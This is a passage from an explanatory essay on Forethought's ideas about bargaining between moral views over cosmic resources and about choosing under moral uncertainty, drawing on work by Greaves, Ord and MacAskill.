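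The result is much better if one side's needs are easy to satisfy. Suppose fun theorists think that spending the first unit of energy on rich lives achieves 90 percent of their best outcome. The split that gives the hedonists 99 units then gives both sides at least 90 percent of what they want. Forethought's example is an agreement to build a utopia by ordinary standards in the Milky Way and let total utilitarians have every other galaxy.

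Fun theorists differ in how they value resources. One who mainly wants a flourishing civilization to exist somewhere could be content with a galaxy, while one who thinks each new rich life is as good as the first would lose nearly all the value by accepting that deal. Someone who follows the logarithmic rule for copies would want to divide the energy between hedonium and rich lives even with nobody to bargain with, because one unit spent on hedonium and 99 on rich lives would be worth about 75.5 under that rule, more than either pure future.

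Forethought thinks great wealth may make sharing easier, because people run out of things to want for themselves, but points out that selfish wants can also grow without limit. Some people might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as they want 1,000, or might collect galaxies just to own them. Billionaires today give away around 50 billion dollars a year, which is only about 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return.

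A trade can sometimes do better than a simple split. Forethought suggests that hedonists and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. How well this works depends on $k$. If $k$ is 1.05, a universe of rich lives gives fun theorists everything they want and hedonists about 95 percent of their best outcome. If $k$ is 1,000, hedonists get only 0.1 percent. A complex mind nearly as efficient as hedonium can't exist in that case, because it would itself be a rich life and $k$ would be close to 1. Forethought similarly concludes that trade between two views that value resources in proportion to their amount probably gains little if each wants something very specific.

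The two sides could still trade over place and time. Fun theorists might care especially about people alive now and nearby planets, while hedonists might be happy to wait and use distant galaxies.

The greatest danger in bargaining is that somebody will make threats. A group that cares nothing about suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless others handed over their resources. If Carl Shulman is right that pain takes as little energy to produce as pleasure, and $k$ is 1,000, spending one of 100 units of energy on pain would produce 1,000 units of pain. If the other 99 units supported rich lives, the hedonistic total would be −901. If they ran hedonium, it would be 98,000. By the hedonistic measure, carrying out the threat could ruin a future of rich lives but would only slightly reduce the value of a hedonium future. This comparison assumes that pleasure and pain count equally.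 Someone who gives pain a hundred times as much weight as pleasure would find the hedonium future slightly worse than nothing.

Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats closely, and researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because doing so could make threats more likely. Bargaining can also fail if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. For instance, most people might vote to outlaw hedonium, even in galaxies they had no use for. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survives, the future would on average be worth less than 1 percent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade have raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

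### Choosing while unsure

A single person may also be unsure which view is right. Suppose you are 90 percent confident that value is pleasure multiplied by complexity, and 10 percent confident in hedonism. You might treat this like any other uncertainty and choose the option with the highest expected value. Rich lives are worth 100 on both views. Hedonium is worth 0 on the first view and 100,000 on hedonism, so its expected value is 10,000. This calculation favours building hedonium, even though you think it is probably worthless. It would favour rich lives only if you were less than 0.1 percent confident in hedonism.

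Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that the same thing happens with theories about the value of larger populations. In one of their examples, people alive today could accept a 10 percent lower quality of life for a hundred years to settle 100,000 planets. On their rough figures, the total view has 100 million times as much at stake in this choice as a view that counts only existing people. Anyone whose confidence in the total view is slightly more than one hundred-millionth of their confidence in the other view should then favour settling the planets.

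Hedonism doesn't always produce the largest numbers, though. Suppose you are 99 percent confident in hedonism and 1 percent confident in an additive view that gives complexity a weight of 100,000. Hedonium is worth 100,000 on both views, but the expected value of rich lives is 100,100, so rich lives are now the better choice. The view on which more is at stake tends to determine the choice, and it is easy to invent a view on which an enormous amount is at stake.

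Giving priority to complexity works even worse if we do it by assigning complexity infinite value. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 percent sure that he should, but gives 1 percent credence to the view that lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If that view makes lying infinitely bad, the 1 percent is enough to rule it out. But he should also give some small credence to the view that letting people die is infinitely wrong. Once both choices carry a chance of infinite value and of infinite disvalue, neither has a defined expected value, so we can't use expected value to choose between them.

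One response is to follow whichever theory you find most likely. Greaves and Ord point out that if your most likely theory has only 10 percent of your confidence, this can make you choose something you are 90 percent sure is much worse. Your choice also depends on how you count theories. Suppose you give 40 percent to hedonism and 20 percent each to multiplication, priority, and addition with a very large weight. If you count all four separately, hedonism is the most likely, so you build hedonium. If you count the other three as versions of fun theory, fun theory has 60 percent, so you build rich lives.

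Another response is to put the theories on a common scale with equal stakes. Suppose the best outcome under each theory scores 1 and extinction scores 0. Hedonists then score hedonium at 1 and rich lives at 0.001, while people who multiply score hedonium at 0 and rich lives at 1. With 10 percent confidence in hedonism and 90 percent in multiplying, hedonium has an expected value of 0.1 and rich lives about 0.9, so the change of units alone has reversed the choice.

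But a scale of this kind depends on how large the universe is. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of it we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. *No Easy Eutopia* points out that, for choices of a fixed size, anyone using this scale would have had to cut the weight they gave to theories without an upper limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been. It seems absurd for a theory to matter less because there is more it could apply to. Forethought prefers scales that equalize how much values typically vary, or that start from cases where two theories seem to agree. On these scales, theories without an upper limit still tend to have the most at stake in choices between good futures.

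MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that absolute theories like the one that worries Doug might only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another. We could then use the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option points for the options it beats. Priority for complexity would count in proportion to our confidence in it and could no longer override everything else. This doesn't help with hedonism, which does measure how much better one outcome is than another.

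MacAskill's saturation view avoids extreme gambles by setting an upper limit on value. If a guaranteed future reaches half the limit, it is better than any gamble that offers a less than 50 percent chance of a better future and nothing otherwise. But the limit applies only within that theory, so someone who thinks the theory is probably right but gives some credence to the hedonistic total still has to decide how to compare the two.

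We might also ignore extremely small probabilities. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with this, since otherwise a mugger could get your wallet by promising an astronomically large reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. But they think the total view deserves at least about 1 percent confidence, so taking it seriously is more like insuring a house than paying the mugger. If hedonism deserves similar confidence, it still wins in our example when we ignore tiny probabilities, because 0.1 percent is enough.

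Finally, you could divide the energy between the two views as if they belonged to two people, giving each a share that matches your confidence in it. With 10 units for hedonium and 90 for rich lives, hedonists would get about 10 percent of their best outcome and people who multiply would get 90 percent. But if both views value a future in proportion to the energy spent on what they favor, this split never has a higher expected value than the better of the two pure futures. To justify it, you would have to think that the first units matter more than the last, or care more about avoiding a total loss than about the average result.
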